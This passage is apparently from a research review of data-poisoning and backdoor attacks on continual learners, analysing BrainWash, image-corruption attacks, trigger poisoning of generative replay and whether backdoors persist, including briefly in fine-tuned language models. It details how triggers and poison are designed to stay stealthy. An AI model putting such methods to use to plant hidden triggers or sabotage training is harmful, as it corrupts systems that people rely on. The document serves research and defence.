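Random noise also caused considerable forgetting. The next table averages the results over the fifteen combinations of learner and dataset, for both noise limits.

| Last task's data | Forgetting, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Last-task accuracy, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Forgetting, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Last-task accuracy, $\epsilon=0.3$ |
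|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.6 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 62.1 |
| Random noise | 3.7 | 61.3 | 13.7 | 49.0 |
| Cautious | 11.2 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Reckless | 14.2 | 40.8 | 27.1 | 26.9 |

At the higher limit, random noise alone caused over 40% as much extra forgetting as the reckless attack. This may be because strong noise shifts the running averages in the batch normalisation layers, so the model no longer processes clean old images as it used to. At the lower limit, random noise did almost nothing, while the reckless attack still added more than ten points of forgetting. The result at the lower limit is therefore better evidence that the optimisation works.

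Even the cautious attacker lowers last-task accuracy substantially. At $\epsilon=0.3$, it gave up about 3 points of forgetting to keep 8 points of last-task accuracy, but that accuracy was still 27 points below the clean run. At $\epsilon=0.1$, it was 15 points below. Whether the victim would notice depends on whether they have a clean test set and some idea of how hard the new task should be.

The optimisation is also imprecise. An attacker who can ignore last-task accuracy should always cause at least as much forgetting as one who can't, yet the cautious attack caused more in 9 of the 30 comparisons. The single-step approximation or ordinary variation between runs may be responsible. Abbasi and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, and some of the controls suggest considerable variation. On miniImageNet, EWC's last-task accuracy was 7 points higher with weak random noise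 than with clean data, while RWALK's was 13 points lower.

### How good the reconstructed images must be

Abbasi and colleagues ran most of their remaining tests on EWC. To measure the value of model inversion, they repeated the CIFAR-100 attack with three sources of old data:

| Old data used by the attacker | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 5.2 |
| Inverted images, no penalties | 23.6 |
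| Inverted images, with penalties | 28.8 |
| Real images from the old tasks | 28.2 |

Real images gave the attacker no advantage over good reconstructions. Even crude reconstructions produced more than three quarters of the extra forgetting. Apparently the attacker only needs images that reveal which parameter changes would harm the old tasks, even if those images wouldn't convince a person.

Attacks that don't target the old tasks can also cause much of this forgetting. Abbasi and colleagues poisoned the last task with three attacks designed for ordinary, one-off training. Unlearnable Examples, which adds noise intended to stop a model from learning anything useful from the data, caused 21.4 points of forgetting and cut last-task accuracy to 3.7%. DeepConfuse caused 19.4 points of forgetting and MetaPoison 22.9. The reckless BrainWash attack caused 29.1, so targeting the old tasks added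 6 to 10 points, assuming the noise limits were the same. The cautious version did better than MetaPoison on both measures, causing slightly more forgetting (24.7 points) and leaving last-task accuracy 7 points higher.

When Abbasi and colleagues raised EWC's penalty above its best setting, the attack weakened only marginally and the learner's overall performance suffered badly. In another test, with CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, forgetting rose with both the noise limit and the share of the last task's images that the attacker altered. They conclude that altering a small share can still be effective, although their main results assume the attacker controls every image.

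The attack also worked at different points in a longer sequence. With CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks of five classes, poisoning the tenth task caused 17.5 points of forgetting, the fifteenth 14.6 and the twentieth 14.0, compared with about 1 to 2 points without poison. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the decline in forgetting to the poisoned task making up a smaller share of all the training data. But EWC never returns to earlier data, so that share can't directly affect the last round of training. EWC's penalty, which accumulates over more tasks, seems a more likely cause.

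Changing the network made more difference. With ANCL on CIFAR-100, the reckless attack added 30 points of forgetting to ResNet-18 but only 11 to RegNetX. Abbasi and colleagues take this as evidence that BrainWash doesn't depend on the architecture. The attack worked on both networks, but it added almost three times as much forgetting to ResNet-18.

### BrainWash against replay

Two tests on CIFAR-100, in the class-incremental setting, used learners that store 1,000 old examples and replay them. One learner used plain experience replay (ER). The other, ER-ACE, changes the loss to reduce sudden disruption when new classes arrive. The attacker was reckless, with noise up to 0.3, and either relied on model inversion or could read the stored examples.

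| Last task's data | ER | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.9 (71.2) | 9.8 (80.1) |
| BrainWash, inverted images | 23.1 (53.8) | 16.6 (55.1) |
| BrainWash, stored examples | 27.7 (49.5) | 17.0 (55.9) |

With inverted images, the attack forced only 4 to 7 points of forgetting, compared with 24 points in EWC on the same dataset. Replay probably explains much of the difference, since the learner keeps training on real old images, but the setting also differed. The test had no random-noise control, and unoptimised noise of this strength added 7 points to EWC's forgetting, so it isn't clear that the optimisation contributed anything here. Reading the learner's stored images made the attack more effective against ER but barely helped against ER-ACE.

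The attacker could only read the store. Abbasi and colleagues leave out attackers who can change it, which they consider a much simpler problem. In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025) target the stored examples. Their attacker has no access to the model's internals, sees only its final labels and uses data that doesn't overlap with the victim's. They report significant vulnerabilities in a range of replay-based learners, so replay gives less protection once poison gets into the store.

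### One task's images and nothing else

The attacker in Pawlak and colleagues' study supplies the data for one task and doesn't know when the victim will use it. The attacker can't calculate gradients without access to the model, so they leave the labels correct and apply ordinary image corruptions from a published set designed to test how well classifiers handle poor images. The set includes blur, noise, reduced contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

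The simplest attack, BASE, applies one corruption to every class in the task. A second attack, BAIT, corrupts only half the classes. If the task contains two classes and one is blurred, a model can separate them by detecting blur, without learning what either object looks like. The researchers expected the classifier to rely on this shortcut.

They worked in the class-incremental setting, mainly with learners that keep no old examples, and averaged their results over five runs. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. CIFAR-100 started with a task of 50 classes, followed by five tasks of ten classes each, and Tiny ImageNet started with a task of 100 classes, followed by five tasks of 20 each. The attacker poisoned the third task of CIFAR-10 or the fourth task of the other two datasets.

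The table shows final accuracy on clean test images, without and with the poison, when the corruption is Gaussian blur. LwF stands for learning without forgetting, and joint training means learning all the tasks together. The replay learner continues ordinary training with a store of 2,000 old examples. The past-task figures on CIFAR-100 are calculated from averages over all six tasks, so their last digit may be slightly off.

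| Learner and dataset | Attack | Past tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | BASE | 62.3 → 59.1 | 50.2 → 39.9 | 63.9 → 65.4 |
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | BAIT | 62.3 → 43.8 | 50.2 → 41.9 | 63.9 → 50.2 |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | BASE | 30.6 → 17.3 | 61.7 → 45.5 | 69.7 → 68.6 |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | BAIT | 30.6 → 23.5 | 61.7 → 44.3 | 69.7 → 62.3 |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | BASE | 23.0 → 12.5 | 47.3 → 23.3 | 65.9 → 58.6 |
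| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | BAIT | 23.0 → 17.5 | 47.3 → 33.9 | 65.9 → 62.0 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | BASE | 17.8 → 19.0 | 35.9 → 25.6 | 57.2 → 57.4 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | BAIT | 17.8 → 18.2 | 35.9 → 22.4 | 57.2 → 56.8 |
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | BASE | 93.4 → 94.1 | 93.6 → 0.1 | 92.4 → 93.1 |
| Replay, CIFAR-10 | BASE | 73.9 → 74.7 | 74.8 → 0.0 | 86.4 → 86.9 |

On CIFAR-100, blurring the whole fourth task removed over 40% of the accuracy LwF would otherwise have kept on the first three tasks, which the attacker never touched. A related learner, learning without memorizing, gave almost the same results, losing 13 points of accuracy on those tasks.

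This may be because LwF compares the new model with the old one only on the new task's images. If all of those are blurred, the model has to preserve its old answers on blurred images but can change them on sharp ones. EWC's penalty doesn't depend on the new images in this way, and EWC's final accuracy on past tasks hardly changed on CIFAR-100.

EWC had little accuracy to lose, though. As in other class-incremental tests, it performed poorly even without an attack, with an overall accuracy of just 18% on CIFAR-10. Immediately after the poisoned CIFAR-100 task, two of the attacks had lowered its accuracy on past tasks by 8 and 13 points compared with the clean run. Two tasks later, the clean run had forgotten enough to close the gap. The same might happen with BrainWash, but Abbasi and colleagues always measured forgetting immediately after the poisoned task.

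### Bait and the loss on later tasks

BAIT usually harmed later tasks more than BASE did, although it altered half as many images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered LwF's score by 18.5 points on past tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues describe BAIT as the stronger attack, based on a comparison across many corruptions on CIFAR-100. With blur alone, neither attack was consistently stronger, because BASE did more damage to past tasks on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

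The breakdown of errors on CIFAR-10 suggests how the damage spreads to other tasks. After BAIT, the model almost never predicted the class whose training images were blurred, and it predicted the task's other class far too often, including for images from other tasks. The model had evidently learned to associate sharpness with that other class. Because all the test images are sharp and the class-incremental setting lets the model assign any image to any class, this association could cause errors on every task.

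The model may therefore lose some accuracy on old tasks because it confuses tasks with each other, rather than because it has lost what it learned. In Pawlak and colleagues' maps of the model's outputs, the classes shift slightly but don't collapse together, which supports this reading. The drop still counts as forced forgetting, because the model mislabels clean images from old tasks more often than in the control run. A model given the task at test time might lose much less accuracy, but the researchers didn't test one.

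Joint training and replay, by contrast, failed completely on the poisoned task under BASE but lost nothing on the other tasks. Because training included sharp images from other tasks, the model could learn that blur identified the poisoned classes, so at test time it assigned sharp images from those classes to other tasks. The same sharp images prevented the damage from spreading to those tasks. Pawlak and colleagues caution that their replay result assumes, unrealistically, that every stored example from earlier tasks is guaranteed to be clean.

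### Corruption on almost every image

An attacker without access to the model has to alter a lot of data. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, corrupting 80% of the images in half of the poisoned task's classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. Corrupting less than about 90% of the images in each affected class caused negligible loss, even at the highest severity. A few clean images are probably enough for the model to learn what the class normally looks like.

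Pawlak and colleagues argue that this requirement is easier to meet in continual learning than elsewhere, because one supplier may provide all the data for a task. The same supplier would contribute only a small fraction of a conventional training set.

The severity of the corruption matters less than the share of images corrupted, but the mildest corruptions act like data augmentation (harmless variation that developers add on purpose) and cause almost no damage beyond the poisoned task. Using several corruptions also weakens the attack on other tasks. When the attacker split LwF's poisoned CIFAR-100 task among five corruptions, the loss on past tasks shrank from 13 points to 3, while the loss on the poisoned task doubled to 33.

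The victim may still not notice, because developers often hold back part of the new task's data for validation. If the supplier has blurred all of that data, the validation images are blurred too, and the model scores reasonably well on them while doing much worse on clean images. If the attacker can also poison the validation images, then, BrainWash's cautious version is less necessary than it seems.

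### The cost of less access

Pawlak and colleagues compare earlier attacks by whether the attacker needs data from several tasks or only one, and whether the attacker needs the trained model. They place Li and Ditzler's 2022 attack, Han and colleagues' attack, and PACOL in the most demanding group, which needs both the model and data from several tasks. BrainWash needs the model and data from one task, while their own attack needs only data from one task. The classification overstates PACOL's requirements, because its black-box version doesn't need the victim's model.

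| Attack | Trained model | Earlier data | Data altered in the main tests | Tasks the attacker can aim at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ditzler, 2022 | After every task | Yes | 5% to 20% of each later task | One chosen task |
| PACOL, black-box | No | Similar images | 1% to 5% of two tasks | One chosen task |
| BrainWash | Once | No | All of the last task | All earlier tasks |
| Single-task corruption | No | No | All images in half or all of one task's classes | No particular task |

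Lacking the old data weakens the attack very little if the attacker has access to the model. In the BrainWash test on EWC, reconstructed images worked as well as real ones. An attacker could in principle target a single task by reconstructing only that task's images, though Abbasi and colleagues always attacked all the earlier tasks together.

Losing access to the model as well weakens the attack much more. Adding random noise requires no knowledge of the victim, so the random-noise controls in BrainWash show what an attacker without the model would achieve on the same learners and datasets. At the higher noise limit, that attacker would have caused about 10 points of forced forgetting, compared with 24 with the model. At the lower limit, the attacker would have caused close to zero, compared with 11 with the model. An attacker without the model therefore has to make conspicuous changes to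 cause substantial forgetting.

An attacker with neither the model nor images similar to the old ones also can't choose which tasks suffer, and the damage depends heavily on the victim's method. Blurring a task's images hurts LwF but doesn't harm a replay learner's performance on other tasks. The black-box PACOL attacker has similar images but not the model, and can target one task by altering a few per cent of the data. Such images are therefore especially useful to an attacker who can't obtain the victim's model.

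## A backdoor that turns into forgetting through replay

An attacker can also cause forced forgetting by planting triggers in the training data. In Kang and colleagues' version, called continual input-aware poisoning, the attacker adds triggers to training images but never to test images. The model learns the poisoned task well, then starts misclassifying that task's clean images once training moves to the next task.

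The victim uses generative replay, with a separate generator for each task. Each generator is conditional, meaning it takes a label, such as 7, and produces a matching image. The attacker can alter a task's data only while that task is current. They have no access to the victim's classifier, generators or replayed images, so they train their own substitutes. Unlike label flipping, the attack needs no real images from earlier tasks.

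### How the false label outlives the trigger

1. The attacker adds triggers to some of the current task's images and gives those images false labels. The trigger varies with the image.
2. The classifier learns to associate the false labels with the triggers. It still classifies clean images correctly, so testing it on the current task reveals nothing wrong.
3. The victim trains a generator on the same poisoned data. The generator keeps the false labels but fails to reproduce the triggers.
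4. During the next task, the victim mixes the generated images into the training data. Some show an ordinary-looking 0 with the label 1, and no trigger explains the label.
5. The classifier learns wrong labels for ordinary images and begins to misclassify clean images from the old task.

### One hundred replayed images

Suppose a generator trained on the first task of Split MNIST produces 50 images of 0s and 50 of 1s, and 20 of the 100 have the wrong label. The table shows the 0s. The 1s are the same with the two labels swapped.

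| Replayed images of 0 | Trigger kept | Trigger lost |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, labelled 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Trigger, labelled 1 | 10 | 0 |
| No trigger, labelled 1 | 0 | 10 |

If the generator reproduces the triggers, the ten mislabelled 0s all have triggers, and every ordinary-looking 0 has the correct label. The new classifier learns the backdoor but still recognises clean 0s, so the attack causes no forgetting. If the generator loses the triggers, the ten mislabelled 0s look just like the other 40.

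But the 40 correct labels still outnumber the ten wrong ones. A classifier that matched these frequencies would give a clean 0 an 80% probability of being a 0, and so classify it correctly. One that memorised the replayed images and copied the label of the most similar one would be right about 80% of the time. In this example, the lost triggers alone should therefore lower accuracy by 0 to 20 points, but the losses in the experiments were much larger.

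### Designing triggers that a generator can't learn

Kang and colleagues set three aims for the attack:

- Effective: the classifier should soon forget the poisoned task, despite replay.
- Stealthy: accuracy on the task should stay high while the task is current.
- Robust: the poison should withstand defences applied to both the classifier and the replayed data.

The first two aims conflict. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels on Split MNIST without adding triggers, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards, which a victim would notice immediately.

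They therefore adapted a backdoor from Nguyen and Tran (2020), *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, in which a network generates a different trigger for each image. Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, let $y'$ be a randomly chosen wrong label, and let $\hat x$ be another image. The network $B_{y'}$ produces triggers for the label $y'$, and $\odot$ multiplies an image by a trigger pixel by pixel. Each training example has one of three roles:

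| Role | Image | Label | Share in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | $x\odot B_{y'}(x)$ | $y'$ (false) | 25% |
| Cross-trigger | $x\odot B_{y'}(\hat x)$ | $y$ (true) | 15% |
| Clean | $x$ | $y$ (true) | 60% |

The backdoor examples train the classifier to give the false label when an image contains the trigger made for it. The cross-trigger examples contain a trigger made for a different image and keep their true labels, so the classifier learns to ignore triggers that don't match the image. This also defeats defences that search for a single pattern that can change every image's label. The clean examples train the classifier on the ordinary task.

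The attacker trains the trigger networks together with a substitute classifier. The objective adds a diversity loss to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert}{\lVert B_{y'}(x)-B_{y'}(\hat x)\rVert}.$$

This ratio is large when two different images receive similar triggers, so minimising it makes the triggers vary between images. Neither loss measures future forgetting, because the attacker must choose the poison before the later tasks exist and can't optimise directly for the damage it will do during them.

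A fixed trigger would fail because the generator reproduces it along with the false label, as in the "trigger kept" column above. Random variation isn't enough either. When Kang and colleagues placed squares, triangles and circles of random colours at random positions, a generator easily reproduced them. They argue that input-aware triggers succeed because each trigger depends on its image, and a generator of limited capacity would need many more examples to learn that dependence.

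The cross-trigger examples may also contribute to the forgetting, though this argument isn't in the paper. In the poisoned data, 25 of every 40 images with a trigger have false labels and 15 have true ones. The two groups differ only in whether the trigger matches the image. If a generator drew trigger-like marks but didn't preserve that match, the next classifier would have no way to separate the images with false labels from those with true ones.

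### Accuracy before and after the next task

Kang and colleagues mainly used a conditional Wasserstein GAN (cWGAN), a generator trained against a second network that compares its images with real ones. They also tested a conditional variational autoencoder (cVAE), which learns to compress images into short codes and reconstruct the images from them. Each trigger could change up to 5% of an image's pixels.

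The table gives approximate percentage accuracy on clean images from past tasks. A dash means the paper gives no number in its text. In the two-task benchmark, the model learns ten kinds of clothing from FashionMNIST and then the ten digits, using the same ten labels for both.

| Benchmark and generator | Backdoor / cross-trigger share | No replay | Clean replay | Poisoned replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
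| Split MNIST, cWGAN | 25% / 15% | 0 | – | 25 |
| Split MNIST, cWGAN | 15% / 10% | 0 | – | 30 |
| Split MNIST, cWGAN | 5% / 5% | 0 | – | over 70 |
| Split MNIST, cWGAN, mismatched substitute | 5% / 5% | – | 90 | 35 |
| FashionMNIST then MNIST, cWGAN | 25% / 15% | 14 | 66 | 17 |
| FashionMNIST then MNIST, cVAE | 25% / 15% | – | – | 27 |
| Split CIFAR-10, cWGAN | 25% / 15% | 0 | – | 0 |

The attack was stealthy by the researchers' own measure. On Split MNIST, accuracy on each task was close to 100% while the model was learning it, and accuracy on FashionMNIST reached 93% before training switched to digits. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on the current task was about the same as without replay.

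The two-task benchmark gives the clearest estimate of forced forgetting because the paper reports the control result as a number. Accuracy on the clothing task was 66% after clean replay and 17% after poisoned replay, a loss of 49 points. The attack also removed much of replay's benefit on Permuted MNIST and increased forgetting on a ten-task sequence of handwritten letters and digits.

These attacks alter a large share of the data. PACOL and Umer and Polikar's backdoor worked with around 1% poisoned data in some tests, whereas 40% of the examples in the main experiments here contain triggers, 25% with false labels. When both shares were lowered to 5% on Split MNIST, accuracy on past tasks stayed above 70%.

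The result doesn't fit that pattern when the attacker's substitute classifier had a different architecture from the victim's. This mismatch should have made the attack harder, yet with the same small shares of poison, past accuracy fell to 35%. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. But the mismatched attack did more damage than the matched one, so something else probably differed, perhaps the victim network itself. Kang and colleagues mention no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

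### Evidence that generators lose the trigger

Kang and colleagues tested directly whether the generator loses triggers, using a cWGAN on Split MNIST. They trained detectors to recognise images with triggers, then counted such images in the generator's output. A fixed trigger, a white square in the top-left corner, appeared in almost the same share of generated images as of training images. The share fell much more for input-aware triggers. When 90% of the training images contained one, the detector found one in only 40% of the generated images. The generator therefore lost many of these triggers, though the detector may have missed some that came out distorted.

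In a second test, they trained a generator on data in which 25% of the images had triggers and false labels. They then trained a new classifier on the generated images and tested it on real images with triggers. It misclassified 100% of them with the fixed trigger and 0% with input-aware triggers. Evidently, only the fixed-trigger backdoor had passed through the generator.

These are good reasons to think that this generator drops input-aware triggers on simple digits. The evidence for other generators is indirect. The cVAE attack also caused forgetting, but the researchers tested it only on the two-task benchmark and didn't report how many triggers the cVAE's images retained. They left a theoretical explanation to future work.

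### Whether lost triggers explain the forgetting

The zero in the second test is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Kang and colleagues define attack success here as the share of triggered images that the classifier gets wrong. If they applied that definition as written, the new classifier labelled every triggered image correctly, even though it had learned from a poisoned generator. It presumably recognised the clean versions too, since a trigger changes at most 5% of the pixels. The classifier had lost the backdoor without learning the false labels, as we would expect from the 100-image example, where most labels are correct.

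In the full experiments, the classifier also has to learn new tasks, and poisoned replay may no longer keep it from forgetting the old ones. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks was zero both with poisoned replay and without any replay. On the clothing task, it was 17% with poisoned replay and 14% without replay. Replay therefore seems to have become almost useless, which would cause severe forgetting even if most of the replayed labels were correct.

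Kang and colleagues suggest why this might happen. Training a generator to produce a 1 from a mixture of 1s and mislabelled images contaminates everything it produces for that label, and the triggers tend to become random noise, so the replayed examples aren't just clean images with wrong labels. In their tests, an outlier filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels but was much less effective on the poisoned generators' output.

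The paper also checks the replayed images after the fifth task, using a classifier trained on clean MNIST. The classifier's prediction differed from the intended label for 24% of them, close to the 25% of false labels in the training data. But swaps between the two digits of one task accounted for only about 5 of those 24 percentage points. Of the images labelled 1, the classifier identified about 82% as 1s and only 0.1% as 0s, the other digit in that task. The paper does not make clear whether the attacker could choose false labels from outside the task. If not, many of the mismatches probably came from distorted images, and a clean generator would have produced some of them too. The paper gives no equivalent figures for a clean generator.

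The checking classifier still recognised 76% of the replayed images as intended, so distortion isn't a complete explanation either. The majority argument also doesn't explain why flipping 25% of the labels without triggers reduced current-task accuracy below 20%. These networks were evidently more sensitive to false labels than the small example suggests.

Recording which wrong labels the old images receive would help explain the forgetting. If the classifier labels clean 0s as 1s, replay has taught it false labels. If it labels them as 8s or 9s, it is favouring the newest task, as it would without replay. The researchers could also run the whole attack with a fixed trigger and the same share of false labels. If their explanation is right, this should cause little forgetting, but in their published fixed-trigger experiments they measured only whether the trigger survives in the generator's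 output.

### More faithful generators

A generator that copied its training data perfectly would reproduce each trigger with its false label. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would then fail to cause forgetting, and the next classifier would have the same backdoor as the last one. Improving the generator could therefore protect clean accuracy while preserving the backdoor.

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, studied what stronger generators do with poisoned data, though outside continual learning. They trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, on data with fixed triggers and false labels. In one test they poisoned 10% of a ten-class set of photographs, then generated 1,000 images of the target class, garbage trucks. Of these, 54% had the trigger and showed the wrong object, while 19.4% had the trigger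 and showed a garbage truck. Only 0.5% showed the wrong object without a trigger, the combination that Kang and colleagues' attack needs.

When Pan and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data, most of the generated images with triggers showed the correct object. The model kept the trigger but largely lost the false label, the reverse of what Kang and colleagues describe. Classifiers trained on generated images from models with 1% to 5% poison scored 87% to 97% on clean images, even where the backdoor almost disappeared, so losing a backdoor in generation doesn't necessarily ruin clean accuracy. But Pan and colleagues used no input-aware triggers in their main experiments and much less poison in these classifier tests, so their results don't refute the earlier one.

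### Stored images and labels from the old classifier

A learner that replays stored examples keeps the actual pixels. If a poisoned image enters the store, its trigger stays paired with its false label, so replay should reinforce the backdoor instead of causing forgetting. An attacker would need another method to make such a learner forget. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes one for an insider who can only choose which stored examples the learner replays. The total number of replayed examples is fixed, so replaying more from some classes leaves fewer from others. The insider shifts the mix towards classes whose replay is expected to do the most harm, but keeps it close enough to normal to pass an audit. The attack lowered final accuracy for several replay learners without changing any image or label.

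The source of the replayed labels also matters. Kang and colleagues used conditional generators, which produce an image to match a given label, so a false label can survive without its trigger. In the original version of DGR, the old classifier labels the generated images. Because it is still accurate on clean images, it should label an ordinary-looking 0 that has lost its trigger as 0. It would give an image that kept its trigger the false label, preserving the backdoor. Either way, the new classifier shouldn't learn a false label for an ordinary image, although distorted images could still cause errors. Kang and colleagues tested only conditional generators, so their results may not apply to the original design.

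Later research has done little to settle these questions. Guo and colleagues include DGR and triggers that vary between images, but they study whether a backdoor persists in the classifier rather than what happens to the trigger in the generator. Sharshar and colleagues mention the 2023 attack only in passing and leave generative replay out of their experiments. The most useful next test would combine input-aware triggers with a stronger generator in a continual learner and measure trigger survival and clean accuracy.

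### A backdoor first, forced forgetting later

The attack changes category as training continues. While the poisoned task is the most recent one, the classifier labels clean images correctly but mislabels images with their own triggers, so it has a backdoor. After training on the next task, it also mislabels clean images from the poisoned task. Any accuracy lost beyond what would be lost with clean replay is forced forgetting, even though the attack began with triggers. If the generator copied the triggers faithfully, the same poisoned data would leave a backdoor without causing forced forgetting. Categorizing the attack therefore requires testing the victim's model, even when the attacker's method and intentions are known.

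In their 2023 paper, Kang and colleagues claim the first poisoning attack that promotes forgetting, but the claim overlooks a 2022 attack by Li and Ditzler, which the paper does not cite. The projects may have overlapped, since Kang and Zhang presented an earlier version of their work, *Continual Poisoning of Generative Models to Promote Catastrophic Forgetting*, at a 2022 workshop. Kang and colleagues have a stronger claim to being the first to poison a generator so that its replayed images make the classifier fail on clean inputs.

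## Whether a trigger survives later tasks

Kang and colleagues' attack causes forgetting because a generator loses the trigger. But an attacker who wants a lasting backdoor needs a trigger planted in one task to still work after the victim has trained on several clean ones. There is a plausible argument that the trigger will survive this training, and another that it won't.

| | The trigger lasts | The trigger fades |
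|---|---|---|
| Effect of later training on the weights | A continual learner limits changes that would undo earlier learning | Every new task moves the weights anyway |
| Effect of later training on the trigger | The learner protects the link between trigger and target class like anything else it has learned | Later data contain no triggers, so losing the link costs the model nothing |
| Expected result | A learner that remembers well keeps the backdoor | Attack success falls with each task |

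Umer, Dawson and Polikar relied on the retention argument in 2020 without testing it. Nguyen and colleagues make the same argument about newer learners that forget very little. Lin and colleagues extend it to learners whose replay stores contain poisoned examples, and to learners that freeze part of the network after each task, which preserves any backdoor in the frozen part. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) accepts both that forgetting weakens some backdoors and that replay and regularisation preserve others.

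### When clean training removes a backdoor

The most careful case for fading comes from Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. They studied plain fine-tuning, in which the owner periodically trains a deployed model on fresh data without any protection against forgetting. In their theoretical model, an attacker poisons a share $\alpha$ of the original data once, and the owner then trains on clean data. The number of steps needed to bring the parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean solution is

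$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\big(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b\big)} .$$

Here $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the minimum curvatures of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, and $\gamma_p$ is the maximum curvature of the backdoor loss. If $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are equal, the number of steps is proportional to $\alpha$, so a backdoor planted with 10% poison takes ten times as many steps to remove as one planted with 1%.

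The proof requires the clean loss to have a single minimum, to which clean training always returns. A large neural network has many equally good settings, as EWC assumes, so clean training could stop at one where the trigger still works. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) notes that text triggers are usually rare words, so training on clean text may leave the model's response to them unchanged, although changes elsewhere in the network can still remove the backdoor.

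Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks. They planted three kinds of trigger in models trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned each model 15 times on images that gradually changed, such as digits rotated another 4 degrees at each update. Attack success started at 99% or more and declined over the updates, while accuracy on current clean images stayed high.

Several of their results suggest that backdoors fade because the weights move. Backdoors disappeared sooner when the data changed more between updates or the learning rate was higher. With a schedule that briefly raised the learning rate to 0.5, most backdoors didn't survive a single update, yet the models still scored 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10 after all 15 updates. Backdoors with more visible triggers lasted longer. More poison also helped them last, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it shortened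 their life, contrary to the theorem.

Triggers are also less likely to survive when the later data is more varied. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored language model on between 1,000 and 512,000 examples. Most triggers survived small datasets, but the model had largely forgotten some of them by 128,000 examples. Repeating the same data for up to 25 passes weakened the triggers much less.

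None of these results comes from a learner designed to avoid forgetting. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning works against backdoors mainly because of catastrophic forgetting, and they use continual-learning techniques to make backdoors more durable. In a small comparison in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), training a language model on new tasks with all its parameters free to change reduced accuracy on the old task to 81% and the trigger's persistence to 67%. Freezing some parameters largely preserved the accuracy and fully preserved the backdoor.

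### What EWC protects when 1% of the data is poisoned

EWC's importance formula shows how both arguments could be partly right. What follows is reasoning from the formula, not an experimental finding. If a share $p$ of a task's examples carries the trigger, the importance of weight $i$ is

$$F_i=(1-p)\,F_i^{\text{clean}}+p\,F_i^{\text{trig}},$$

where the two terms on the right average the squared gradients over clean and triggered images separately. With 1% poison, a weight that affects only triggered images gets about a hundredth of the importance it would have if it affected clean images equally strongly.

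Whether so little protection is enough depends on the next task. Suppose that task would prefer a different value for the weight, and that its loss curves around that value with strength $k$. Training settles where the new task's pull balances EWC's penalty, and the weight keeps this share of its original distance from the new task's preferred value:

$$r=\frac{2\lambda F_i}{k+2\lambda F_i}.$$

The following table uses invented values, with $\lambda=50$ and 1% poison.

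| What the weight affects | $F_i$ | $k$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images only, in any task | 0.01 | 0 | 100% |
| Triggered images in task 1 and clean images in task 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 50% |
| Triggered and clean images in task 1, clean images in task 2 | 1 | 1 | 99% |

A weight from a pixel that is black in every clean image belongs in the top row. Clean data never change it, so it needs no protection. The backdoor is most vulnerable where it relies on weights that clean task 1 images hardly use but the next task needs. It is safest where it shares weights with what the network learned from clean task 1 images, because EWC protects those weights to preserve that knowledge. A backdoor probably depends on all three kinds of weights, so the link from trigger to target class can break even if many of them survive.

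The factor of a hundred also assumes that the model fits clean and triggered images equally well. With two classes, the squared gradient is proportional to $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the training label. If $q$ is 99% for clean images and 90% for triggered ones, each triggered image counts 100 times as much as a clean one, so the 1% of poisoned images contribute about as much importance as all the clean data. Some implementations of EWC instead average over both labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and each triggered image then counts only about 9 times as much.

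LwF preserves old outputs only on the new task's images, none of which carries the trigger, so nothing directly preserves the response to it. A replay learner may preserve that response by storing poisoned examples. If 5% of a task's data is poisoned and the learner stores 200 of its examples at random, about ten will have the trigger and the false label. Replaying them reinforces the response to the trigger, whereas the argument for fading assumes that later training does not.

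### Three standard backdoors under LwF

Guo and colleagues tested whether existing backdoors survive later tasks. They planted three kinds in the first task of Split CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet18 on all five tasks with LwF. The three were BadNets (whose trigger is a fixed patch), a dynamic backdoor (whose trigger varies between images) and a clean-label backdoor. All three worked after the first task and failed after two or three more tasks.

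Heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence the model's answer indicate when the backdoor failed. After task 1, the model relied on the trigger in the corner of a dog image and labelled the dog a cat. Later it relied on the dog's face and answered correctly. In a similar test with DGR, the clean-label backdoor failed at task 2, BadNets at task 3 and the dynamic backdoor at task 4.

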